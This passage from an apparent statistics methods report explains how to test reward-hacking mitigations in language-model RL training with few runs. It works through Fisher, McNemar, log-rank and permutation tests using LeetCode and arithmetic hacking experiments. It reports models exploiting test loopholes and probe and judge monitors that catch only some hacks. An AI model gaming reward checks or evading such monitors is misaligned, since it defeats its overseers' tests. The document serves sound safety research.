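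*Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint* (Fay, Mateja and Grieco, 2026) describes a similar failure in a vaccine experiment on catfish. All 20 fish given one vaccine survived a parasite, and all 20 unvaccinated fish died. The standard approximation for the difference in survival gave a p-value of exactly 0 and a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. The vaccine clearly worked, but a sample of 40 fish still leaves some uncertainty about the size of its effect.

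### How often these tests give false positives

Statisticians have used simulations to measure the false-positive rate of the log-rank approximation. Most of these simulations use larger groups than a researcher training models can afford, but even at those sizes the approximation gives too many false positives.

*Resampling procedures to compare two survival distributions* compared several ways of calculating the p-value with 20 and 50 observations per group. With 20 per group, the approximate log-rank test consistently gave too many false positives. Shuffling the group labels (a permutation test) and a related resampling method came closest to the intended rate. With 50 per group, all the methods performed about equally well. *Type I error inflation of log-rank test with small sample size* found false-positive rates as high as 28% in some simulated settings, depending on the sample size,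 the ratio of group sizes and the significance threshold. A permutation version of the test controlled the false-positive rate.

The approximation can be slightly off even in fairly large groups when a test combines several weighted log-rank statistics. Ditzhaus and Friedrich (2018), in *More powerful logrank permutation tests for two-sample survival data*, simulated such tests with 30 to 150 observations per group and a 5% threshold. The approximation gave false positives 5.2% to 6.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 5.5% for the permutation version.

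The approximation is less accurate when the arms are unequal in size. Kellerer and Chmelevsky (1983), in *Small-Sample Properties of Censored-Data Rank Tests*, found the largest errors when the smaller group appeared to have the higher event rate. If a researcher compares three treated runs with many baseline runs, the approximation would therefore be most likely to falsely indicate that the mitigation increases hacking. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* rejects the normal approximation for very unequal groups, especially when one has fewer than five members, and uses a permutation test instead.

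For restricted means, the most detailed results come from Ditzhaus, Yu and Xu (2021), in *Studentized Permutation Method for Comparing Restricted Mean Survival Times with Small Sample*. They tested three methods at a 5% threshold, with groups of 16 to 24 in their smallest experiments:

- The usual approximation gave false positives up to 8.0% of the time. Across all group sizes, its rate was above 5.6% in 70 of 108 settings, which is more than chance in the simulation would explain.
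- A plain permutation test was accurate when the two groups had the same distributions of event times and follow-up. When these differed, its false-positive rate reached 9.5%, and larger samples did not solve the problem.
- A *studentized* permutation test stayed close to 5% almost everywhere. It divides the difference between the groups by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle.

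Ditzhaus and colleagues recommend the studentized version when the two groups have fewer than about 100 members in total. Their simulations do not cover groups of five, where a group with no hacked runs has an estimated standard error of zero. If the researcher assigned runs to groups at random and planned the same length for all of them, the plain permutation test is exact for the hypothesis that the mitigation changes nothing in any run. With five runs per group, that guarantee makes the plain test more useful than the studentized one, which has performed well only in larger samples.

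### When the curves cross

A mitigation might reduce hacking early in training but increase it later. For example, a model that spends its first 200 steps on easy problems might start hacking soon after it reaches the difficult ones. If we plot the share of runs in each arm that haven't yet hacked against the training step, the two curves will cross.

Suppose two baseline runs hack, at steps 60 and 90, and the other three stay clean. Four treated runs hack, at steps 220, 230, 240 and 260, and one stays clean. Different summaries of these ten runs point in different directions:

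| Summary | Baseline | Treated | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked by step 200 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.444 |
| Hacked by step 400 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.524 |
| Restricted mean over 400 steps | 270 steps | 270 steps | 1 |
| Log-rank test | – | – | 0.524 |

The log-rank test adds up the differences between observed and expected onsets, so early differences that favour the mitigation partly cancel later differences that count against it. The restricted means happen to be identical, although the arms behaved very differently.

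More data will not necessarily help, because Ditzhaus and Friedrich show that even in large samples the log-rank test has no power against one kind of crossing, in which the early and late differences cancel. They also reanalysed a trial in which 90 patients with gastrointestinal cancer received either chemotherapy alone or chemotherapy with radiation. The ordinary log-rank test gave p = 0.256, while a version that counts early and late differences with opposite signs gave p = 0.001.

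A researcher must choose between these versions before seeing the curves. Ditzhaus and Friedrich propose a test that combines the two, which gave p = 0.007 for the cancer trial. It suits a researcher who expects the curves to cross but doesn't know where. But it detects any difference between the arms, so a small p-value does not show that the mitigation helped.

If the researcher knows how long the real training run will be, comparing the arms at its final step is simpler. Fay and colleagues recommend this when one treatment does worse at first but better by the date that matters. If every run reaches the chosen step, their main method gives the same p-value as Fisher's test on the number of runs that hacked by then. A team planning to train for 400 steps would care that four of the five treated runs had hacked by step 400, even though they were clean at step 200. The researcher must choose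 this step in advance too.

### When runs have different lengths

Researchers sometimes stop treated runs early to save money, or compare them with longer baseline runs from an older project. Comparing the number of hacked runs is then unfair, because the longer runs had more time to hack.

Suppose the baseline runs last 400 steps and three of the five hack, at steps 120, 250 and 300. The treated runs stop at step 200 without hacking. Fisher's test on the totals gives p = 0.167, but only the onset at step 120 happened while both arms were still training. At steps 250 and 300 the risk set contains only baseline runs, so those onsets add nothing to the log-rank statistic. The one remaining onset was equally likely to occur in either arm if the mitigation had no effect, so the log-rank p-value is 1.

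The log-rank statistic handles runs of unequal length correctly, but the usual way of shuffling labels does not. Each run keeps its length when its label changes, so if one arm has longer runs, shuffling mixes long and short runs across both arms. *K-sample omnibus non-proportional hazards tests based on right-censored data* (2019) states that this shuffling is invalid when censoring patterns differ between the two groups.

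Heinze, Gnant and Schemper (2003), in *Exact log-rank tests for unequal follow-up*, developed two alternatives. The first treats the risk set at each onset as fixed and calculates the probability that the next onset falls in each arm. The second shuffles the onset times but keeps each arm's pattern of run lengths. The Medical University of Vienna offers software for both and reports that the second performed very well in simulations, particularly when follow-up was unequal.

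For training runs, it is usually easier to ignore everything after the shortest planned length, so that all runs have the same number of steps. In the example, this leaves one hacked run of five against none of five at step 200, and Fisher's p-value is also 1. This discards the later onsets in the longer arm, but the shorter arm has no data at those steps to compare them with.

None of these methods corrects for stopping a run because it looked likely to hack. If a researcher ends a run at step 150 because of suspicious responses and records it as censored, the analysis treats it as no more likely to hack next than any other unhacked run, which makes the arm look safer than it was. The researcher should let such runs continue to the planned length, or decide before training starts that any run meeting the stopping rule counts as hacked. If a run ends because a machine failed, it is safe to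 treat it as censored or restart it from its last checkpoint, because the failure has nothing to do with hacking.

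## Three runs per intervention: the 2025 LeetCode benchmark

The tests described so far count runs or rank them. The first version of the LeetCode benchmark, which Wong, Engels and Nanda published in December 2025, reported in how many runs the model hacked, but its significance tests compared the models' answers to individual problems. With three runs per intervention, comparing answers can lead to very different conclusions from comparing runs.

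### Ten monitored arms with three runs each

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps, with the same loophole as in their later study. Most of their interventions used a monitor to flag suspected hacks. A *penalty* subtracted 3.0 from the reward of a flagged response, which cancelled the reward for passing the tests. *Screening* left flagged responses out of the training update. The researchers tried both with five monitors:

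- the environment's own labels, or "ground truth", which identify every hack correctly;
- the same labels with random errors, so that 90% were right;
- the same labels with 70% right;
- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations;
- a judge, which is a second language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that reads the response.

Each of the ten combinations had three seeds, for a total of 30 runs. The benchmark also covered inoculation prompting, which asks the model to hack during training and drops the request afterwards. Hacking during training is expected with this method, so the number of runs that show it doesn't measure whether the method worked.

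The table gives some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the true share of runs that hack.

| Arm | Hacked runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Judge, screening | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| Probe, screening | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| 90% accurate labels, penalty | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Probe, penalty | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |

Seeing no hacking in three runs rules out very little. If 71% of runs under the probe penalty would hack, all three would still be clean 2.4% of the time (0.29³). If half would hack, all three would be clean one time in eight. The intervals for the best and worst arms overlap, and with three runs per arm, even a difference between all runs hacking and none hacking isn't significant under Fisher's test.

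Combining arms helps a little. The researchers concluded that penalties reduce hacking more than screening does. One of the 15 penalty runs and four of the 15 screening runs ended up hacking in more than 20% of their test responses. A two-sided Fisher's exact test of that difference gives p = 0.33.

The researchers reported high variability and warned that "looking at only a single run would often have led to incorrect conclusions". In one comparison of hacked and clean runs, they left out standard errors and p-values because there were too few runs.

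### A significance test over problems

Most of the benchmark's significance tests worked differently. Each trained model answered 113 test problems ten times, which gave 1,130 responses per model and 3,390 per arm. For each problem, the researchers averaged the 30 scores from an arm's three models. They did the same for three models trained with the loophole closed, and then used a paired t-test, with a threshold of 0.01, to check whether the differences averaged zero:

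t = d̄ / (s / √113)

Here d̄ is the average difference over the 113 problems, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The standard error in the denominator therefore depends on how much the differences vary from problem to problem.

Chance differences between training runs mostly affect all the problems together. A run that finds the loophole will use it on many problems, which raises d̄ but may add little to s. The formula therefore doesn't measure how much the result of a fourth run might have differed.

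Suppose one of three treated models hacks in half of its responses to every problem. The other two never hack, and neither do the comparison models. The average difference is 16.7 percentage points. With ten responses per problem from the hacking model, s is about 5.3 points, so the standard error is 0.5 points and t is about 34. If the hacking model instead hacks every time on half the problems and never on the rest, t is still about 11. Both results are significant at the 0.01 threshold, which requires a t above 2.6.

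If we compare runs instead, the same six models show no statistically significant difference between conditions. Fisher's exact test, comparing one hacked run out of three with none out of three, gives p = 1. An ordinary t-test on the six run averages gives t = 1 and p = 0.37.

The test over problems would work just as well with one model per arm, a sign that it does not measure variation between runs. The researchers trained some variants of the loophole only once and sensibly reported no significance tests for those.

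### The run as the unit of analysis

*Pseudoreplication* is treating repeated measurements of one thing as if they were independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that records a million data packets in a single run, which is "one experimental unit, observed a million times". The guide's rule is to count units at the level where the experiment draws new random conditions. When a researcher tests a mitigation, that level is the training run.

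Other recent work on language models also treats the training run as the unit of analysis. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats the checkpoints of a run as repeated measurements of that run, so saving more checkpoints does not increase the sample size. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) trains with three seeds and calculates its intervals from three values, regardless of how many test questions each model answers.

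The guide advises beginners to summarize each run by one number and compare those numbers. This works for coding scores but can fail for hacking. With three values, a 95% t-interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, instead of the usual 1.96. If one model hacks in half its responses and the other two never hack, the interval runs from an impossible −55% to 88%. If none of the three hack, the interval has zero width. An exact interval for the share of runs that hack avoids both problems, and is 0% to 71% when none of the three do.

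### Between-run and within-run variance

Suppose an arm has k runs and each trained model gives m responses. Run i has its own true hacking rate pᵢ, which we would learn exactly if the model answered forever. The variance of the arm's average hacking rate is

Var = B / k + W / (k × m)

where B is the variance of pᵢ between runs and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of single responses within a run. More responses per run shrink only the second term. More runs shrink both.

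Suppose half of all runs hack in 50% of their responses and the other half never hack, which simplifies the benchmark's split between clean and hacking runs. The average hacking rate across runs is then 25%.

- Each run's rate is 25 points from the average, so B = 0.25² = 0.0625.
- The within-run variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for hacking runs and 0 for clean ones, so W = 0.125.

With three runs of 1,000 responses each, the variance is 0.0625/3 + 0.125/3,000 = 0.02083 + 0.00004. The standard error is the square root, or 0.144. Treating the 3,000 responses as independent gives a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 3,000) = 0.008, which is 18 times too small. It would be correct if each response came from a separate run.

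| Runs | Responses per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.079 |

Ten responses per run are almost as informative about the average as 100,000 per run. In this example, the 3,000 responses are as informative as nine independent ones would be.

Three runs can include zero, one, two or three that hack, so the measured rate will be close to 0%, 17%, 33% or 50%. The usual 95% interval treats the responses as independent and extends less than two points either side of the measured rate, so it will almost never contain the true average of 25%.

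False positives are just as common. Suppose a mitigation does nothing, and each arm has three runs of this kind. The two arms have the same number of hacking runs with probability 20/64. Otherwise their measured rates differ by about 17 points or more, which is always statistically significant in a test on 3,000 responses per arm. The mitigation would therefore appear to help or harm in about 69% of experiments.

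For other outcomes, the variance between runs is usually closer to the sampling variance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, trained the same recipe with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. In the example above, it is 500 times the sampling variance of a single run's score, because models tend to end a run hacking most of the time or not at all.

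### What the benchmark's test does support

The paired t-test over problems is a reasonable way to compare particular trained models. It treats the 113 problems as a sample from a larger set, so a significant result means that one condition's three models would probably also hack more than the other condition's three on new problems of the same kind. A company needs to know this when it has already trained several models and must choose which one to release. The test doesn't show what will happen if the company uses the same mitigation in its next training run.

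Each of the three runs under the probe penalty produced at most three hacks in the 200 × 256 = 51,200 responses generated during training. This is very strong evidence that those particular runs were clean, but the sample is still only three runs.

The benchmark counted an intervention as successful if its models did not hack significantly more than the models trained without a loophole. The test is so sensitive that a single run that hacks heavily makes an intervention fail. The main danger is that an unreliable intervention passes because its three runs happened not to hack.

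The same limit applies to the benchmark's most surprising result. With ground-truth labels, both the penalty and screening produced models that solved more problems than those trained without a loophole (p < 0.01). The researchers wondered whether removing hacks might improve learning. But the p-value comes from comparing two sets of three models, and coding skill also varies by seed, so those models may have been better by chance.

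Some of the benchmark's other analyses treated each run as one data point. The correlation between the monitor's accuracy and the model's final coding performance was 0.83 across the 15 screening runs and 0.75 across the 15 penalty runs. After adjusting for monitor accuracy, coding performance was 2.3 points higher with screening than with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3, p = 0.03). These analyses account for differences between runs, so they are better evidence about the methods.

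### A significant difference between identical runs

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem long before they trained language models this way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The averaged curves were far apart, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, although there was no real difference between the groups.

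A single split doesn't show how often this happens. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and one of them always puts the five best runs together. Henderson and colleagues don't say how they chose their split. Their p-value is also surprisingly small, since a permutation test on ten final scores can't give less than 2/252, or 0.008. They averaged t-tests over the whole of training rather than running one test on the final scores.

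Even so, the demonstration shows that averages over five seeds can differ greatly by chance. Henderson and colleagues noted that some papers averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best of several. They recommended many runs and proper significance tests, but said that no single number of runs would suit every experiment.

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) repeatedly drew two samples from distributions with the same average and counted how often each statistical test wrongly found a difference. Each draw represented one run's final performance, so the sample size was the number of seeds. One of the distributions had two peaks, as distributions of hacking rates often do. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs to estimate their uncertainty, gave far too many false positives with small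 samples. The researchers advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs.

When both arms have the same distribution, a permutation test that lists every assignment and counts ties has a false positive rate no higher than its threshold, even with five runs per arm. Colas and colleagues also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, but they used random shuffles instead of a full list, so the excess false positives they found when the distributions were the same presumably come from that approximation.

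### Ten seeds instead of three

The project's conclusions became less optimistic as it grew. The 2025 benchmark reported that ground-truth monitors could stop hacking while keeping performance equal to or above that of models trained without a loophole. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version, still found that the best interventions performed comparably without a significant increase in hacking, but described variability across runs as a challenge. Wong and colleagues used ten seeds per arm in the 2026 study and concluded that no intervention fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

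The largest change concerns penalties. In 2025, no run under the probe penalty hacked, and no run under the judge penalty ended up hacking in more than 20% of test responses. In 2026, most runs under the standard probe and judge penalties hacked. It is tempting to conclude that the three seeds in 2025 were lucky, but much else had changed:

| | 2025 benchmark | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per arm | 3 | 10 |
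| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Probe's training data | hacks that used this loophole | unrelated examples of deception |
| Probe's AUC | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3 235B |
| Judge's instructions | described the loophole | did not mention it |
| Hacked run | hacks outnumber correct responses | the same, or the model degenerated |
| Test problems | 113 | 238 |

AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen honest response. The 2026 probe was much weaker on this measure and caught only 51% of hacks at its standard setting. The 2025 judge caught about 85–95% of hacks during training but also flagged many honest responses. The 2026 judge caught 67% in tests before training. Wong and colleagues found that monitors that flag more responses suppress hacking better, so weaker monitors could explain much of the change.

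Luck alone does not explain the probe result very well. If each run with the probe penalty had a 60% chance of reward hacking, the probability of three clean runs would be 0.4³, or about 6%. If each run had an 80% chance, the probability would be under 1%.

The 2026 study also includes a probe much closer to the original. Wong and colleagues trained it on responses from the first three unmonitored runs, then used it as a penalty in runs with those three seeds and seven new ones. It suppressed hacking in both groups, and none of the three repeated seeds hacked, which agrees with the 2025 result. However, according to an appendix, these runs used the medium-difficulty problems. Easier problems reduce hacking on their own, so the probe may not account for the whole reduction.

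Longer training is another possible cause. A run that was clean at step 200 would have counted as clean in the 2025 benchmark, but it could still hack by step 400. Counting the 2026 runs that had already hacked by step 200 would show roughly how much this matters. The new rule about degenerated models matters less, because degeneration was rare.

Of the differences between the two studies, the one for screening with ground-truth labels is the most likely to be luck, because the monitor was perfect in both. In 2025, the three models hacked in an average of 0.9% of test responses, so none can have hacked in more than 2.7%. In 2026, four of ten runs hacked. If the true rate was 40% in both studies, three runs without hacking would occur 0.6³ = 22% of the time. Fisher's test comparing none of three with four of ten gives a two-sided p-value of 0.50 (or 0.59 if we double the one-sided value),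 so the two results are compatible.

Run length could also explain this change. The 2025 researchers had already noticed hacking rising slowly in some of the screening runs, and another 200 steps may have let it become dominant. Separating the two explanations would require training the original 200-step arm with more seeds and leaving everything else unchanged.

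## Runs that share a seed or a starting checkpoint

Many experiments train the same seeds in both arms, so each seed gives one baseline run and one treated run. The usual analysis compares the two runs within each pair. For counts of hacked runs, this comparison gives larger p-values than Fisher's test in most small experiments, and with five pairs the p-value can never be below 0.05.

A researcher can also start every run from the same partly trained model, one that has already begun to hack. Three seeds can then give convincing evidence about whether the mitigation reduces existing hacking, but they don't test whether it prevents hacking from starting.

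### Three of five against none of five, with p = 0.25

*Probe with Participation Trophies*, the study of training with random rewards, compares two sets of five runs. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose in three runs of one set and none of the other. Fisher's two-sided p-value for those counts is 0.167, but the study reports 0.25 because its runs were paired. The same statistics would apply if the outcome were reward hacking.

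The researchers trained OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters, for 500 steps. One arm rewarded correct answers for the first 50 steps, and the other rewarded wrong answers. For the remaining 450 steps, both arms assigned rewards by coin flip. A run counted as a success if its accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points from start to finish.

| Seed | Starting accuracy | Final accuracy, correct answers rewarded first | Final accuracy, wrong answers rewarded first |
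|---|---|---|---|
| 777 | 13.0% | **90.5%** | 1.5% |
| 888 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 999 | 20.0% | **62.0%** | 16.5% |
| 1001 | 14.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 1002 | 14.5% | **54.0%** | 9.0% |

Successes are in bold. Seeds 777, 999 and 1002 succeeded in one arm only, which makes them *discordant pairs*. The other two seeds failed in both arms.

The *exact McNemar test* uses only the discordant pairs. If the early rewards made no difference, the success in each of these pairs was equally likely to fall in either arm. The probability that all three successes fall in the first arm is then (1/2)³ = 1/8, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25.

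In general, suppose k pairs are discordant and s of them go against the main trend. The two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × (1/2)ᵏ × [C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, s)]

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The *sign test* applies the same formula to scores. It counts how many seeds scored higher in each arm and drops ties.

Fisher's test gives a smaller p-value because it allows more arrangements. There are 120 ways to choose three successful runs from ten. Of these, 40 include both runs of some pair, since there are five pairs and eight choices for the third run. In the other 80, the three successes come from different seeds, as in the real data. Ten of those 80 arrangements put every success in the first arm, and none of the 40 do. The one-sided p-value is 10/120 for Fisher's test and 10/80, or 1/8, for McNemar's.

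Adding concordant pairs doesn't change McNemar's p-value. Elsewhere in the same study, the researchers trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical stored responses and rewards in 16 pairs of runs. The later version alone improved by more than ten points in three pairs, and the earlier version alone did so in none. The other 13 pairs were concordant, so the p-value is again 0.25.

### Why five pairs are never enough

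With five pairs, the strongest possible result is that every run without the mitigation hacks and no run with it does. The paired test then gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. Fisher's test gives 2/252, or 0.008, for the same ten runs.

| Pairs | Exact McNemar, perfect split | Fisher, perfect split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
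| 8 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |

A McNemar test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance, which means at least twelve runs. If half the baseline seeds hack and the mitigation works perfectly, a researcher needs about twelve pairs to expect six discordant ones.

Using scores instead of counts does not remove this limit if the test only swaps the two runs within each pair. Five pairs give 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements. In the arithmetic experiment, the accuracy differences between the arms were 89.0, −0.5, 45.5, −0.5 and 45.0 points. Eight of the 32 arrangements give a total at least as far from zero as the real one, so the p-value is 8/32, or 0.25 again. Each −0.5 is a difference of one question out of 200. If both of those seeds had favoured the first arm by one question instead, the p-value would have been 2/32, or 0.0625.

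### What a shared seed fixes

Pairing is useful if the two runs in a pair tend to have similar results for reasons unrelated to the mitigation. A shared seed might make their results similar because it gives both runs the same training problems in the same order. But reward hacking also depends on which responses the model happens to write, and the seed may not control that.

In a pilot comparison in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, which studies how to check responses for hacks on a limited budget, the two runs of a pair already had different responses at the first training step, before any mitigation could have affected them. Even if the first responses match, a mitigation that changes one reward changes the next update, and the two models then write different responses.

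The random-reward study offers a rough check on whether some seeds are lucky whatever the starting checkpoint. The researchers used the same eight seeds to train from each of twelve OLMo-2 checkpoints, for a total of 96 runs. Fifteen runs ended with an accuracy of at least 50%. If some seeds were lucky, these runs should have clustered in a few of them, but six seeds had two each, one had three and one had none. The check is imperfect because the starting checkpoints differed.

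A more direct check is to repeat the same condition with the same seed. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* with a robot-control model that they did not train further. The seed fixed the scene, but the model still chose its actions partly at random. On a task with a 54% success rate, three attempts with the same seed included both successes and failures for 60% of seeds. This figure would be about 75% (1 − 0.54³ − 0.46³) if the scene had no influence, so the scene mattered only moderately. When the researchers also seeded the model's random choices, all three attempts had the same outcome for each of the 100 seeds tested.

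Researchers could do the same for reward hacking by training a few baseline seeds twice. If two runs of the same seed agree no more often than runs of different seeds, pairing has no benefit. The repeated runs would also show how much the arms could differ without any mitigation. In the robot experiment, 43.2% of failed attempts succeeded on a plain repeat, so the correction system can't be credited with all of the 63.5% that succeeded when the researchers repeated them with it.

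If training were fully repeatable, a single discordant pair would prove that the mitigation changed something, without any McNemar calculation, because the two runs would otherwise be identical. It would not prove that the mitigation helps, because even a useless mitigation changes the rest of training. Showing that it helps would still require testing whether discordant pairs favour the runs with the mitigation more often than chance would explain.

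### When to ignore the pairing

Fisher's test is usually defensible for comparing counts of hacked runs in small experiments with paired seeds. If the shared seed has no effect on hacking, the runs are independent and the test is correct. If the seed tends to make both runs in a pair end the same way, it shifts the counts in both arms together. Large differences between the arms then arise by chance less often than the test assumes, so false positives are rarer.

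Fisher's test would be misleading if sharing a seed made the two runs in a pair end differently. Suppose that in four of five pairs exactly one run hacked, with a coin flip deciding which, and that in the fifth pair neither did. All four hacked runs would fall in the same arm 12.5% of the time (2/16), but Fisher's test gives that result a p-value of 0.048. It is hard to see how sharing a seed could have this effect.

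Ignoring the pairing also does not reduce power in small experiments. With 13 or fewer runs per arm, every result that is significant at 0.05 under the exact McNemar test is also significant under Fisher's test. This is because a significant McNemar result requires the arms to differ by at least six hacked runs, and at these sizes a difference of six is always enough for Fisher's test.

With 14 pairs, McNemar's test can give a smaller p-value than Fisher's exact test. Suppose that runs hack in both arms for four seeds, only in the baseline arm for six, and in neither arm for four. Ten of the 14 baseline runs then hack, compared with four of the 14 mitigation runs, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.057. McNemar's test gives 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, because it ignores the eight seeds that had the same outcome in both arms.

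As with Fisher's and Barnard's tests, the researcher should choose the test before the runs finish, since a perfect split of five pairs gives a p-value of 0.0625 or 0.008 depending on the test. Listing each seed's outcome lets readers calculate both. A new small experiment can avoid the problem by using ten different seeds and assigning them to the arms at random.

### Starting from a model that already hacks

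In an ordinary experiment, the model has to find the loophole during each run, and much of the variation between runs comes from when or whether it does. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* removes this source of variation by starting its runs after the model has found the loophole.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B without a mitigation for 80 steps in Wong and colleagues' LeetCode environment, by which point 24.2% of its responses were hacks. They started every arm from this checkpoint and trained each run for another 40 steps. At 256 responses per step, each run has about 62 hacks in its first step, so no run can avoid hacking just because it never found the loophole.

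The main comparison is between two arms that differ only in which responses they check against the real tests. Each arm can check only about a third of the responses that pass the ordinary grader, and each replaces the reward for a detected hack, normally 3.5, with −2.5. One arm starts with problems on which few of the 16 responses passed, because an undetected hack gets the largest boost there. The other takes the problems in random order.

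Each arm had three seeds, and runs with the same seed saw the same problems at every step. The researchers recorded the arms, the main measure and the decision rule in a dated log before the runs began. Choosing the measure in advance matters because a continuous outcome can be summarized in many ways, such as the average over all 40 steps, the average over the last ten or the final value.

The table shows the hacking rate over the last ten steps, as a share of responses.

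| Seed | Fewest passes first | Random order | Difference in points (95% interval over prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 36.33% | 36.3 (31.7 to 40.9) |
| 2 | 0.00% | 51.68% | 51.7 (46.7 to 56.6) |
| 3 | 0.16% | 45.00% | 44.8 (40.1 to 49.6) |

With random ordering, hacking rose well above its starting level in every run. With the other ordering, it almost disappeared, within about ten steps.

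### How three seeds can be convincing

If we record only whether hacking persisted, the result is three of three against none of three. The p-value is 0.25 for McNemar's test and 0.10 for Fisher's. The researchers instead used a t-test on the three differences, which also takes account of their size:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation / √3) = 44.3 / (7.7 / √3) = 9.9

With three differences, t must exceed 4.3 for significance at 0.05. Here p = 0.010.

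The t-test's lower p-value depends on the assumption that the differences come from a normal distribution, which the other two tests do not need. Under that assumption, three differences between 36 and 52 make a fourth near zero very unlikely. Three values are too few to check the assumption, and hacking rates often violate it because runs tend to hack heavily or not at all.

Suppose the better ordering removes hacking in 80% of runs and fails completely in the rest. All three runs would still succeed with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and the data would then look just like the table. The t-test is therefore good evidence that the ordering matters, but weak evidence that it works every time.

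Starting every run from the same checkpoint makes the normality assumption more plausible because it removes chance differences in whether a run discovers the hack, but large differences between seeds can remain. When the researchers started from the same checkpoint and checked every passing response, but gave detected hacks the same reward as ordinary failures, the hacking rate over the last ten steps ranged from 1.4% to 21.1% across three seeds. A researcher who had trained only the seed with the lowest rate would have thought the mitigation almost eliminated hacking.

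The t-test can also overstate the evidence when three differences happen to be close together. Checking individual responses at random, instead of all the responses to a problem, raised the average hacking rate over the 40 steps by 41.3, 40.3 and 40.5 points compared with the better ordering. Because these figures are so similar, t is 140 and p is about 0.00005. For random ordering by problem, the differences were 30.9, 41.5 and 36.4 points, with p = 0.007. The first effect is not a hundred times better established just because its p-value is over a hundred times smaller, and its average is only slightly larger.

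Evidence from outside the comparison can make up for some of this weakness. The researchers repeated the better ordering in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic environment, using a different model that had also begun to hack. The hacking rate ended below 1% in all three runs with this ordering, compared with 50% in the one run with random ordering. The better ordering therefore worked in all six runs across two environments, which is more persuasive than a very small p-value from three runs.

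### Where pairing pays off

Sharing seeds added almost nothing to the comparison of hacking rates. One arm was near zero for every seed, so subtracting it left the other arm's variation unchanged. Pairing was much more useful for coding performance. Over the last ten steps, the share of correct responses was:

| Seed | Fewest passes first | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 38.2% | 38.9% |
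| 3 | 34.2% | 32.6% |

The two columns rise and fall together, probably because the seed determined which problems appeared in those steps and some problems were harder. The average difference is −0.2 points, with a standard error of 3.8 points if we treat the six runs as unrelated, but 1.0 if we compare them within pairs. An unpaired experiment would need about 16 times as many runs to be as precise.

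A researcher can therefore use the same seeds in both arms, then compare coding performance with a paired test and the number of hacked runs with Fisher's test. They should write this into the plan in advance.

### Intervals over prompts and tests over seeds

The intervals in the hacking table come from resampling the 640 combinations of step and problem within each pair of runs. They don't include variation between seeds, because problems in the same run are not independent replicates of training. For the average hacking rate over all 40 steps, the three intervals run from 28.6 to 33.2 points, from 39.2 to 44.0, and from 34.2 to 38.6. No two overlap, so at most one can contain the mitigation's average effect across seeds. A 95% interval based on the three seeds runs from 23 to 49 points, more than five times as wide as any of them.

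Both approaches lead to the same conclusion for this comparison, but they can disagree. When the researchers checked every passing response, they also compared two rewards for detected hacks: the ordinary failure reward and the −2.5 penalty. Attempted hacks in the last ten steps were more common with the ordinary failure reward, by 42.9, 1.8 and 15.1 points in the three seeds. The interval over prompts excludes zero for every seed, yet the t-test across seeds gives p = 0.242. The ordinary failure reward did worse in all three pairs, but the difference varied too much for three seeds to give a useful estimate of its average.

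*LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper disagreement between tests over games and tests over seeds. It compared two methods of training models to play Connect Four, with three seeds each. The results differed in ten of 180 paired games, and each time the same method lost and the other won. A McNemar test over games gives p = 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.002. But all ten games came from one seed and repeated the same sequence of moves. The other two seeds tied, so the sign test over seeds has one informative pair and p = 1. In seven more seeds, each method did better on two and they tied on three.

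### Removing hacking instead of preventing it

Runs that start from a model that already hacks test whether a mitigation removes hacking, rather than whether it prevents it. A mitigation can do one without the other. For example, making the loophole harder to find does little once a model already uses it. Penalizing detected hacks might work well when there are 62 in the first step, but in a run that starts from a model that doesn't hack, there is almost nothing to penalize until hacking begins to spread.

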